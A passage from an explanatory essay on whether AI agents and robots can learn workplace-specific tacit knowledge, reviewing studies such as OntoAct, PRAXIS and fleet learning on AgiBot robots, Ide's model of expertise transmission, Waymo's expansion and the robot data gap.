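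Customers have good reasons to refuse to let their data be used for training. A bank's code may reveal how it detects fraud, and a law firm owes its clients confidentiality. Firms whose unwritten methods give them an advantage have the most to lose by sharing them with a model that their rivals also use. If such firms opt out while students and hobbyists allow training, the shared model will mostly learn how students and hobbyists work.

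Dong and colleagues say that training on live sessions requires rigorous anonymisation to protect users' privacy and their employers' proprietary methods. But the more of a firm's methods anonymisation removes, the less situated knowledge the model can learn. Anonymisation removes much less of the information about general habits, such as how to name a variable or when to ask a question.

Training on the customer's own device, as Kongsilp intends for his small models, would keep the records private. The customer could then let the model learn from everything, including material that no contract would allow to leave the premises. But each model would have to learn from one user's reactions, far fewer than the millions a day that Cursor collects.

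## Whether agents can learn the unwritten rules of a particular workplace

A new employee who knows the trade well still spends the first months learning things that are true only of their new workplace. They might learn that one service breaks whenever somebody changes another, that the person who understands the billing system works in a different department, or that staff follow the rule about filing a form before a repair only when the repair is large. Some of this is the situated knowledge that Hayek described, and some is habit that the staff have never thought to mention.

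A general model, however capable, cannot know a workplace's unwritten rules in advance. Suppose two firms run the same software and publish the same manuals, but one must restart its payment service before each update and the other must never do so. Everything the model learned in training fits both firms equally well, so the same advice to both will be wrong for one of them. A more intelligent model might guess which practice is more common or realise that it should ask, but it can get the answer only from the firm.

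An agent working inside a firm has three main ways to learn the unwritten rules. It can interview the staff, work out lessons from records of past work, or try things and keep notes on the results.

### Interviewing the staff

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that interviews employees to find out what a company's data tables mean. It starts with a table's name, its columns and the company's formal hierarchy, and then repeats a cycle:

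1. It greets an employee, starting near the bottom of the hierarchy to avoid bothering managers.
2. It asks about something missing from its description of the table.
3. It adds the answer to the description.
4. It scores the new description out of ten and lists the remaining gaps.
5. It decides whether to continue with this employee or try another. If the employee has mentioned a colleague who may know more, the agent goes to that colleague next.

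The last step lets the agent learn whom to ask, which an organisation chart often doesn't show.

Zuin and colleagues ran the agent 864 times in simulated companies of 20 to 200 people, with the language model GPT-4o mini playing every employee. One employee knew everything about the table, and knowledge of each column had spread from that person through the company like an infection. The agent spoke to this employee in only about 30% of runs. In the rest, it had to assemble its description from people who each knew part of what it needed.

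The headline result of 94.9% "full-knowledge recall" means that in 820 runs the final description mentioned every column. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent already had the column names when it started. A language model acting as judge gave the descriptions 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the originals but only 2.65 for coherence. The interviews would also have taken a lot of staff time. In the largest companies, the agent approached employees about 36 times on average to document a single table.

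The simulated employees were also unusually good informants. They could always put their knowledge into words, because it was text in their instructions, and they had no jobs to protect. A real employee may prefer to remain the only person who understands a system, especially if the interviewer seems likely to replace them. Staff are also unlikely to tell the company's software about a safety rule they all ignore. Even willing experts may describe their work badly, as the mathematics tutors in Cho and colleagues' experiment did. Zuin and colleagues are trying the agent on real employees at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where the researchers work. They report better documentation so far but give no figures.

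### Working out lessons from records

Records can fill some of these gaps, because they show what people did even if no one would have thought to mention it. A maintenance log may record that a machine stopped, what the technician replaced and whether the machine started again. To extract a lesson, an agent finds the symptom, action and result in each record and looks for incidents that repeat or connect. It then replaces the names of particular machines with their roles, such as "the store that supplies the stopped machine", and checks the resulting rule against the records.

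*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on simulated factories in Factorio, a video game about building production lines. Its benchmark, Tacit-FLE, puts an agent in charge of an existing plant with one hidden fault. The agent receives maintenance logs, live readings from the machines and sometimes a few operating notes. It has between 30 and 75 turns, in which it can inspect, open or replace a unit, refill a store, or wait. A wrong repair uses up a turn and leaves the plant broken, so the agent can infer that its diagnosis was probably wrong. The benchmark replaces the game's familiar names with codes so that the agent can't rely on what it has read about Factorio.

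The agent often has to combine several records. In one log from a plant, machine mat-193 stopped and the technician found mat-205 destroyed. In another, mat-228 stopped and mat-193 was the destroyed machine. Together, the logs suggest that mat-205 supplies mat-193, which supplies mat-228. If mat-228 stops again, the cause may be mat-205, two machines back. According to an operating note, the small stores inside the line are normally empty, but an empty store of raw material means that its supply has failed. Someone who had run the plant for years would know all this without checking the records.

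In OntoAct, the researchers' own system, a language model proposes such connections and rules, and an ordinary program checks them. During a repair, the model has to list the readings that would support its diagnosis. If a reading contradicts the diagnosis, or the repair doesn't work, the program marks the diagnosis as refuted.

Lee and colleagues compared OntoAct with ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The share of faults they repaired was:

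| Plant size | ReAct, no records | ReAct, up to five relevant records | OntoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (28 faults) | 39.3% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Medium (36 faults) | 52.8% | 52.8% | 83.3% |
| Large (40 faults) | 45.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% |

Simply giving the model relevant records did not help overall, but the agents did much better when they first worked out what the records, taken together, implied. The strongest competing method, which writes its rules in ordinary language, repaired about 65% of faults at each size.

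Every agent could try repairs, and Lee and colleagues did not test one that couldn't, so the scores don't show how much the agents' own experiments contributed. The results by fault type give some indication. When the agent had to trace a chain of dependencies, ReAct without records repaired 5 of 44 faults and OntoAct repaired 31. When the fault was of a kind absent from the logs, ReAct without records repaired 21 of 28, just by inspecting units and trying things, and OntoAct repaired 25. So an agent can find an unrecorded kind of fault by trial and error, but seems to need the plant's history to trace a long chain of dependencies.

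Unguided trial and error would also be expensive in a real factory. In the game's large plants, ReAct without records made about 16 failed repairs per fault, compared with 1.6 for OntoAct, but replacing a machine there takes only 15 seconds.

The simulation made the agents' task easier in other ways. Software wrote the logs from templates, so they were always accurate, with none of the cursory entries a technician might leave. The researchers also specified in advance which kinds of component and relationship OntoAct could use. Each agent began work on each new fault without the results of its earlier repairs, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent would get better at running one plant over several months.

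### Practising on code that already works

Trial and error is much easier in software, where an agent can run a program thousands of times without breaking anything. The agent can also read the whole program first, which might make practice unnecessary. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRAXIS* with programming tasks from 25 real projects. A coding agent solved 19.1% of them. When the researchers gave it the source code of every function that the correct solution used, its success rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of what it had learned from the code brought a relative gain of only 4.8%.

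In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document-search engine. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. Among other things, the function should have registered its language model in a shared directory, because other parts of the program look for the model there and silently use a default one if they don't find it. No document or comment in the project stated this rule, and the agent never looked for it because it didn't know anything was missing. The physicists who stood their laser's capacitor on the bench didn't know they were missing anything either.

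PRAXIS, the system that Jiang and colleagues built in response, makes the agent practise in a project before it does any real work there:

1. The software picks existing functions that contain business rules or have many connections to other functions.
2. A language model writes a description of each function and a set of test inputs, and the software deletes the function's contents.
3. The agent rewrites the function from the description.
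4. The software runs the new and original versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ.
5. The agent revises its version, for up to three rounds. If it still can't match the original, it gets to see it.
6. The agent turns the differences into written lessons. Each lesson says when it applies, what the rule is, what the evidence was and how reliable it seems.

The agent then has to find the right lesson at the right moment, which is difficult if it doesn't know it needs one. PRAXIS therefore stores lessons on a dependency graph, a map of which functions call each other or use each other's data. It attaches each lesson to the function it came from and copies it to other functions, up to four links away, where a language model judges it relevant. When the agent later opens one of these functions, the lessons appear alongside the code, so the agent doesn't have to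 search for them. It would see the lesson about the shared directory, for example, while working on a connected function.

Each lesson has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only those that score at least 0.7. If the agent learns the same lesson twice, with scores c₁ and c₂, the combined score is

1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

Two scores of 0.7 therefore give 0.91. This treats the two lessons as independent evidence, although the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice. Scores also change with use. A score of c becomes 1 − 0.8(1 − c) after a successful task to which the lesson contributed, and 0.8c after a failed task. So a lesson at 0.7 rises to 0.76 or falls to 0.56, and one failure could hide a true lesson that didn't cause it. But an agent's memory needs a way to drop lessons, since local rules change.

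With PRAXIS, the agent solved 42 of the 131 tasks (32.06%), only six more than the best rival (27.48%). Jiang and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage in the share of tests passed per task, but give no such result for tasks fully solved.

Practice also accounted for only part of the improvement. The same agent solved 25 tasks without PRAXIS and 36 with a version of PRAXIS that took its lessons straight from the source code, with no practice. So 11 of the 17 extra tasks solved with full PRAXIS came from reading the code and storing and presenting the lessons well. This fits badly with the researchers' claim that agents cannot recover such knowledge by analysing source code. Much of the knowledge the agent lacked seems to have been in the code, but the agent did not have it available when it was needed.

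The gains also varied with the underlying model. GPT-5.5 rose from 16.03% to 42.75%, while Qwen3.6-Plus rose only from 25.95% to 27.48%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that practice helps most when a model is strong in general but has seen little of the particular field. When they also let the agent add lessons from real tasks as it worked, its results improved in most of the four fields they tested and got worse in none. This is modest evidence that an agent can keep learning a workplace's rules through notes alone.

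PRAXIS needs a working original to compare with and a quick, harmless way to run it, and a hospital ward has neither. This kind of practice also teaches an agent only what the code does. An agent could learn that the program rounds prices down, but it would have to ask someone to find out that the finance department has been requesting a change for a year.

### Whether a lesson holds at the next firm

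The fact that mat-205 supplies mat-193 applies to one plant, while a rule such as "if a machine has stopped, check whether the store that supplies it is empty" might hold in thousands. OntoAct keeps the two apart, which would make it easier to share the general rules without the facts specific to each plant. But Lee and colleagues built a separate set of rules for each plant and didn't try one plant's rules in another. Jiang and colleagues likewise had the agent practise separately in each project. Neither experiment shows how much an agent could carry from one workplace to the next.

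Lessons vague enough to apply everywhere may not be useful. Jiang and colleagues also tested SWE-Exp, a method that collects lessons from agents' past work. It solved only 7.83% of the tasks, fewer than the language model solved without any agent tools. They attribute this partly to lessons that were too general to capture a project's conventions. Their explanation deserves some caution because they were comparing SWE-Exp with their own method.

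General knowledge also becomes less useful when the local rules are unusual. Lee and colleagues tested their agents in Mars, a survival game whose rules researchers can alter. OntoAct scored 29.7% under the normal rules and 1.3% when the rules for terrain, survival and crafting had all changed, even though it had 200 records of play from the altered world. Some of the drop may be because the altered world was harder.

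This limits how much pooling can help. Suppose a job requires 100 lessons that take equally long to learn, of which 60 apply everywhere and 40 apply only at one firm. Pooling could supply the 60 on the first day, but the agent would still have to learn the other 40 on site. It would therefore become competent at most 100/40 = 2.5 times as fast, however many other firms used copies of it, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. The gain could be larger if working in many places also made agents quicker at discovering local rules.

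Pooling lessons still works well inside a firm, because all its agents can share one memory. PRAXIS has to practise only once in each project, and any agent that works there later can use the lessons. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI systems will have to learn complex work one organisation at a time, but learning each one need not take long if the agent can practise on a copy of its systems. It will take much longer where the agent has to wait for real incidents.

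Firms may also refuse to share lessons that would be useful elsewhere, as the rival laser laboratories did. Storing these lessons in an agent's memory gives firms another reason to be cautious, because a departing employee could copy the file in a minute. Previously, a competitor had to hire away several experienced people to get the same knowledge.

A firm can, however, use a general model and keep its lessons in a memory on its own computers. The lessons then stay out of anyone else's model, as long as the firm's contract stops the developer from training on what the agent sends. If most firms do this, agents could become good at local work while the shared model learned little from it, and each new firm would have to start almost from the beginning. That would be a problem for Patel's idea of one AI learning every job, though it wouldn't stop AI systems from doing those jobs.

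### Where the next experts come from

Interviews and work records are useful only if somebody at the firm knows how to do the work. People usually learn how to do it as juniors, and junior work is often the easiest to automate. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), the economist Enrique Ide models what happens to tacit knowledge when machines take over more junior work.

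In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of these and novices do the other N − I, one per task. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill.

Suppose each project needs four novices. There are as many novices as experts, so only a quarter of the experts can find enough staff, and competition ensures that these are the most skilled quarter. The whole next generation therefore learns from them, and average skill rises. In the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of

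(N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled people are more common. With four novices per expert and θ = 0.5, output doubles every generation.

Now suppose machines take over one more task, so that each project needs three novices. Output rises at first, because the machines do the task better and the spare novices allow more experts to work. But the top third of experts now do the teaching instead of the top quarter. Every novice still has a job, but some learn from weaker experts and later become weaker teachers themselves. This alone lowers the long-run growth factor from 2 to √3, about 1.73.

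Ide assumes that novices have no savings and that nobody will lend to them against a skill that a lender can neither verify nor repossess. They therefore cannot pay the best experts for a place, even though it would raise their later earnings. The most they can do is work for nothing, and automation reduces how much of the novices' work the best experts need.

Automation can instead speed up growth if it saves experts so much time that they can run more projects, because the best experts may then end up with more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better. That evidence is indirect, because it shows young workers doing worse in occupations exposed to AI but doesn't show whom they work for instead.

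The growth figures are based on the assumptions that novices copy their mentors perfectly and that human skill has no upper limit, so they are not forecasts. The assumption that novices learn from being near experts has better support. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company in which young engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues.

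In the baseline model, machines do routine work and learn nothing from the experts. Machines that did learn from them could reduce the problem. Skill spreads slowly in the model because each expert can teach only a few people. An agent that had learned from the best experts could help any number of novices, as the customer-support tool did, and it would still be available after those experts retired.

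But workplaces change, and somebody has to work out how to handle a new machine or regulation before there are records to learn from. If agents have taken over the work through which people used to learn, fewer people may be able to do this in twenty years. Later agents would then have weaker examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a shorter-term version of this worry, that top workers who rely on a tool will stop supplying it with good replies.

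The harm from a shortage of experts depends on how well agents can discover new rules for themselves. PRAXIS doesn't need a living expert, though it does need the working code that experts left behind. Where agents can safely test their own ideas, a shortage might do little harm. Elsewhere, a firm that stops training juniors is relying on machines to learn the job before its senior staff retire. If they don't, the firm will need years to train replacements and may have few people left to teach them.

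## Whether what one robot learns improves the others

Fleet learning means training one shared policy on the experience of many robots, then sending it back to all of them. A policy is the model that turns a robot's instruction and what it senses into movements. For fleet learning to work, a movement that suits one robot has to suit the others too, but robots and their surroundings vary. Motors wear at different rates, cameras point in slightly different directions, and the table in one building may be a little higher than the table in the next. Software agents can pool their experience more easily because they all run on much the same kind of computer.

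### How 96 robots trained one policy

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, by Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (October 2026), describes a method called Collective Experience Learning, which they tested on fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots. The robots come from AgiBot, a company that employs some of the researchers. The robots learned five jobs: arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing two screws into a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. The packing job has ten steps and takes two to three minutes.

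Operators first demonstrated each job by remote control, and the policy learned to imitate them. The robots then tried the job themselves while operators watched and took control whenever something went wrong. By training on these corrections, the policy learned how to recover from its own mistakes, which it could rarely learn from smooth demonstrations.

After that, nobody showed the robots any more movements. They improved by repeating a cycle:

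1. Each robot attempts the job. A person marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. The software adds successful attempts to a pool shared by the whole fleet.
3. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end.
4. It searches the pool for the ten most similar moments in successful attempts, comparing the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
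5. It trains the policy more heavily on those moments, and on the second before and after each, by having it copy what the successful robots did.
6. The robots receive the updated policy and carry on working.

If a robot knocks the lid off while closing the phone box, the failure label doesn't record what went wrong. But other robots have probably closed the box from nearly the same position, and the search can find those attempts. The software uses failed attempts only to choose which successes to learn from, and the policy never copies the failed actions.

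The software controls this choice by giving each one-second stretch of successful action a priority, w. The chance of using a stretch in training is proportional to its priority, which changes after each search:

new w = 0.88 × old w + overlap

The overlap, from 0 to 1, is the share of the stretch that falls within a moment the search found. New stretches start at 0.5. After one search, a stretch that matches completely rises to 1.44 and one that doesn't match falls to 0.44, so the matching stretch is more than three times as likely to be used. The factor of 0.88 makes the influence of old failures fade.

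Concentrating on weak points makes sense for long jobs, because one failed step makes the whole job fail. If the ten steps of phone packing were independent and equally reliable, a robot that succeeded 79.2% of the time overall would get each step right 97.7% of the time. To succeed 98.3% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues analyse a simplified job of this kind and find that the benefit of one more successful example of a step is proportional to the square of that step's failure rate. One more example therefore helps four times as much for a step that fails 20% of the time as for one that fails 10% of the time.

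A large fleet also has to keep learning while some of its robots are out of action. During the 96-robot run, which lasted a working day, something broke down every 22 minutes on average. The other robots kept going, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time to faults. Yu and colleagues estimate that if every update had waited for all the robots to finish an attempt, the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts.

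### What the pooled practice added

The researchers tested each policy on two robots that had contributed nothing to its training, with 60 trials on each. The success rates were:

| Job | After demonstrations | After corrections | After fleet learning | Robots in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 |
| T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Phone charger | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 |
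| Stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 |
| Phone packing | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 |
| Mean | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | |

Human teaching produced most of the improvement, but the fleet's own practice added 16.3 percentage points, cutting the average failure rate from 19% to 2.7%. A factory might accept a robot that fails once in 37 attempts but would have little use for one that fails once in five.

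The final policies also did better than six people operating the same robots remotely, who succeeded 80.7% of the time on average. The operators had to work through the robots' grippers and cameras, so this doesn't mean that the robots are more dexterous than people. Some operators were also much better than others, with success rates at phone packing ranging from 25% to 95%.

Larger fleets generally produced better policies. In phone packing, the policy scored 79.2% before practice. After practice, it scored 50.8% with four robots, 70.8% with eight, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96, so practice with four or eight robots made it worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not have collected enough varied successes to match the different ways the policy failed.

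Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the benefit came from having more robots or from more total practice. The improvement from 64 to 96 robots is also uncertain, because it amounts to four trials out of 120.

When the researchers switched off the search and trained on the pooled successes at random, the 16-robot fleet reached only 64.2%, 15 points below its starting point. The result also fell to 75.0% when they sent out a new policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500, and to 57.5% when they left out the extra second on either side of each moment. This casts doubt on the view that machines will learn quickly once they can share their experience, because these robots also needed a good way to choose which shared successes to train on.

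*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier experiment. Adding robots' own attempts to their training data brought modest gains, but these levelled off, and performance could even fall over two to four rounds. A likely reason, given in *CoachSI* (2026), is that a robot's own attempts contain few successes of a kind it can't already produce. To address this, *CoachSI* uses an AI model that can interpret images to give the robot verbal instructions on what to do next. The robot then trains on the resulting successes until it can manage without the instructions.

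A large fleet may partly solve this problem by luck. Suppose the policy happens to seat the lid in a good way once in 1,000 attempts. Each robot in the 96-robot run made about 100 attempts, so any one robot would probably never do it. The whole fleet made 9,834 attempts and would do it about ten times, and every robot could then learn from those successes. But if the policy never does something, a fleet of any size will have no examples of it to learn from.

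### Learning what an action is worth

Yu and colleagues' method uses failed attempts only to look up successful ones. A failed attempt to make tea may contain three minutes of excellent work before a spill, and a policy that copies only successful attempts learns nothing from those three minutes. In *Learning while Deploying* (May 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to learn more from such attempts. They trained a single policy for eight jobs on a fleet of 16 AgiBot robots. Four jobs involved restocking shop shelves and fridges. The other four were making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails and packing shoes, and each took three to five minutes.

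The reward in this study is sparse: 1 if the job ends in success and 0 at every other moment. One number has to account for thousands of small movements. To spread it over them, a second network, called a critic, estimates how good it is to take an action a in a situation s. This estimate, Q(s, a), is roughly the chance that the attempt will eventually succeed. The training software moves each estimate towards

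r + γ^H × V(next situation)

Here r is the reward received during the action, almost always 0. V is the value of the situation the action leads to, H is the number of time steps the action lasts, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make distant rewards count for less.

The critic's estimates therefore improve from the end of the job backwards. Serving the tea leads directly to a reward, so the critic first learns to give a high value to a full pitcher beside three cups. It then learns to give a high value to filling the pitcher, which leads to that situation, and eventually to putting in the leaves. If the robot then spills the tea, the critic can give the spill a low value without lowering its value for the good work before it.

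V also depends on which actions the robots have tried in a situation. Suppose six out of ten recorded actions are worth about 0.9 and the other four about 0.1. Their average is 0.58, which is too low for a robot that would choose one of the better actions. Wang and colleagues' critic instead learns the whole spread of values and uses a point near the middle, which here would be 0.9. When the values are widely spread, it uses a lower point to avoid overestimating. The software then adjusts the policy to favour actions that the critic rates highly, but keeps it fairly close to what it learned by imitation.

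The average score across the eight jobs was 0.76 after training on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on existing recordings raised it to 0.88, and four hours of live practice by the fleet raised it to 0.95. The four long jobs improved most, from 0.68 to 0.91.

This 0.95 includes partial credit. For the shop jobs, the researchers counted complete successes, but for the long jobs they scored each step and gave half marks for small flaws or a single retry. A robot that completes seven of eight steps perfectly and fails the last scores 0.875, even though it hasn't finished the job. So the result can't be compared directly with the 97.3% that Yu and colleagues report, which counts only complete successes.

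In this study, operators also took over whenever they judged that a robot needed correcting, and their actions went into the training data along with the robot's own. The later study didn't use these corrections, so it is better evidence that robots can improve from their own practice. AgiBot staff worked on both studies, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### Judging results and resetting the scene

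Even without corrections, the 96-robot fleet needed people to judge each attempt and put everything back in place. Outside the lunch break, it completed about 24 attempts a minute. Judging and resetting take less skill than guiding a robot's hands, but the work still grows with the size of the fleet.

A smaller experiment suggests that AI could do much of it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, let a single robot arm practise eight tasks in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer or putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out. The robot didn't have to restore the scene after each attempt. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra looked at the table and worked out which tasks were possible. The system then chose among these, favouring tasks that had recently gone badly. The weight of each task was normally

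1 − recent success rate

so a task that succeeded 40% of the time was six times as likely to come up as one that succeeded 90% of the time. After each attempt, GPT-5.6 Terra compared photographs from before and after and decided whether it had worked. In a separate test on 100 pairs of photographs, its verdicts agreed with people's every time.

The robot's average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to rearrange the objects 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. The longest period without help was 48 minutes.

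The AI's perfect score as a judge shows that people may no longer be needed to label results that a camera can see. A photograph is less useful for checking whether a screw is tight. Resetting the scene may be the harder problem. A robot can reopen a drawer, but many jobs, such as mixing a cocktail, can't be undone. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on starting with a policy that can already attempt every task. Their experiment shows how a fleet might practise with less supervision, but it used only one robot, so it doesn't test whether the lessons would help others.

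### Transfer to another robot of the same model

The two test robots in the 96-robot study each packed the phone successfully in 59 out of 60 trials, though neither had contributed to the training. This is good evidence that skills can pass between robots of the same model.

This test is also harder than it sounds, because robots of the same model don't all perform alike. During the 96-robot run, two neighbouring robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while another two failed in most of theirs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could have come from the robots or from how their workstations were set up.

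In the correction stage, when the policy trained on corrections from one robot, its success rate for the stool on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80.0%. Yu and colleagues think the policy may have become too closely fitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. If so, a varied fleet would help in a way that extra practice on one robot could not, because the policy could learn which details are peculiar to one machine and which matter on all of them.

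More robots did not always make corrections more useful. With 16 robots, the stool result dropped back to 63.3%, perhaps because the operators could not watch so many robots carefully. Fleet learning from the robots' own attempts avoids that limit.

### Transfer to another site

All 96 robots in the fleet worked at a single site. A skill learned there might fail in a building with different lighting, tables or boxes, and the study didn't test this.

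Some evidence comes from simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to pick up household objects in various rooms. The starting policy succeeded about 30% of the time. The robot then practised on between one and 144 combinations of object and room, and was tested in rooms where it had never practised. With enough variety in training, its success rate in new rooms was up to 58 percentage points above the starting policy's. But simulated rooms differ mostly in how they look, while real sites also differ in ways a simulation may leave out, such as a sticking drawer or a slippery floor.

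Driverless cars have been dealing with new sites for longer than any other commercial robots that learn from a fleet. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, about eleven years later, in 2020. By the middle of 2025 it was also carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, the last three of which opened within about eight months of one another.

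That pattern suggests that most of what the cars had learned about driving was useful in other cities. It is only rough evidence, because by then Waymo also had better sensors, more money and more experience with regulators. Before opening a service in a new city, Waymo still maps the streets in detail and tests its cars there, at first with a trained person at the wheel. A map of the lanes in Austin is situated knowledge that the cars can't get by driving in Phoenix. All five cities also have mild winters, so success there is little evidence that the cars can drive on snow.

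Waymo's safety record supports the view that the skill carries over, though the best-known figures are already old. The company compared its crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. It reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the margin of error was wide, and Waymo's own staff did the analysis. The total also combines several cities, and most of the miles came from places where the service was well established, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are during their first months somewhere new.

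Narayanan and Kapoor argue that caution made self-driving cars slow to learn. The later cities suggest that much of the long wait went into developing the first competent driving system, and that a company doesn't have to repeat all of it at each new site. A robot that packs phones might likewise need only a short period of adjustment in its second factory, but nobody has yet shown this with nearly as much care as in the 96-robot tests.

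### Transfer to another task or body

Korniak and colleagues also tested whether practice with some objects helped with others. A robot that had practised a single task often became worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. Practising many tasks instead raised success with new objects by up to 39 percentage points.

Policies trained with a critic improved much more on unfamiliar objects than policies that simply imitated their own successes. Even leaving the policy unchanged and having a critic choose the best of 32 suggested actions worked better than imitation. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to learn the value of actions, but it raises a doubt about Collective Experience Learning, which copies successes and trains a separate policy for each job. The robots that became good at packing phones may have become worse at other jobs, which Yu and colleagues did not test. However, Korniak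 and colleagues did not test the failure-guided search, and it might change the result.

The two studies of critics differ on whether it helps a critic to learn the whole spread of values instead of a single number. Wang and colleagues found that learning the spread raised the score on long jobs from 0.78 to 0.91. Korniak and colleagues found that critics of this general type did poorly when trained on several tasks at once, and they suspect that the spreads differ too much between tasks. The studies used different robots, tasks and training methods, so it isn't clear who is right.

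Skills mostly transferred between objects that a robot must grasp in similar ways. Practice with spatulas helped with knives, and adding bottle-shaped objects to the training set helped one method with wine bottles. Even after practising on 144 tasks, another method was much worse with wine bottles than the untrained policy. Practising with more kinds of object helped more than practising with the same object in more rooms. On a second set of simulated tasks, which had less in common with one another, the researchers found forgetting but no improvement on new tasks.

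These steps are small by human standards. Somebody who has learned to pick up a ladle needs no training to pick up a fork. None of the experiments tested a larger step, such as whether learning to pack phones would help a robot learn to bandage a wound faster.

There is even less evidence about moving a skill to a different body. The policy that packs phones produces 16 numbers at a time, seven for the joints of each arm and one for each gripper. An arm with six joints couldn't use them directly, and even an arm with seven might be longer or stronger. The three studies on physical robots all started from the same family of general robot models, called π, so some basic ability seems to carry over between bodies. But each team trained its policy on demonstrations of its own tasks. Fang and colleagues recorded 50 for each task, on the same robot arm that would later practise it.

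At present, pooled practice is most useful to someone who owns many identical robots doing the same job, as a large warehouse or factory might well do. A small workshop with one robot and a different task every week would gain much less, unless a larger fleet of the same kind of robot had already practised similar tasks.

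## Whether physical skill can be learned without large amounts of robot practice

Fleet learning requires many robots in use, but few customers will pay for robots that can't yet do anything useful. Deepak Pathak, the head of the robotics company Skild, described this to the newsletter Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem". Robots at work would produce plenty of data, but they probably need a lot of data to become useful in the first place.

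Developers have several possible substitutes for practice. People can steer robots by remote control, companies can film people at work, and robots can train in simulation. Most recently, researchers have let general AI models control robots directly.

### The 100,000-year gap

In September 2026, Understanding AI reported that the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, held 3,500 hours of demonstrations, which is less than five months of continuous recording.

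Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares robot data with the text and images used to train a large AI model. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view it all. For the conversion from data to time, he cites a social media post by a researcher at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar answer. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, and a person reads 300 tokens a minute without ever stopping:

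15 trillion / 300 = 50 billion minutes ≈ 95,000 years

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, matching the language model's data would take about 100,000 years.

This comparison is useful, but it is a poor forecast because companies can speed up data collection. If they gathered one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount they collected each year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Also, nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model.

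Goldberg doesn't expect a 100,000-year wait. He suggests starting with one useful job and using conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning, wherever learning isn't yet reliable enough. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, did this with parcel sorting and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. This is one answer to the start-up problem, though a robot probably learns little about handling laundry from parcel data.

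### Steering robots by remote control

In teleoperation, a person uses controls to move a robot through a job such as folding a shirt. Software records the camera images and the robot's state throughout. A model then learns to predict the operator's next movement from each moment of the recording (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*).

The recordings fit the robot well because they contain only movements that its own body can make. But each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. To collect a million hours, 500 people, each with a robot, would have to work 2,000 hours each. Collecting a million useful hours would take longer because, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings help with training.

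Remote control also often leaves out touch, as Brooks complained video does, because operators can't feel what the robot is touching. The recordings may be weakest for delicate work, in which people rely on touch most.

Policies trained on demonstrations remain limited by the situations in their data, according to *MotorMind* (2026), and a new task or a different robot often requires new demonstrations.

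However, even a few demonstrations can greatly reduce the practice a robot needs. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded only final success, the robot didn't learn, because random movements almost never drive in a nail and so there was no success to reinforce. Extra rewards for intermediate steps let it learn in 50 hours of training, though with an awkward technique. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours.

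### Video of people at work

Filming people is cheaper because it doesn't require a robot. In May 2026, a company called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore caps with cameras, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. A great deal of video also already exists. Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of it.

A video doesn't capture touch or show which motor commands would make a robot repeat what a hand did. Goldberg adds that software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

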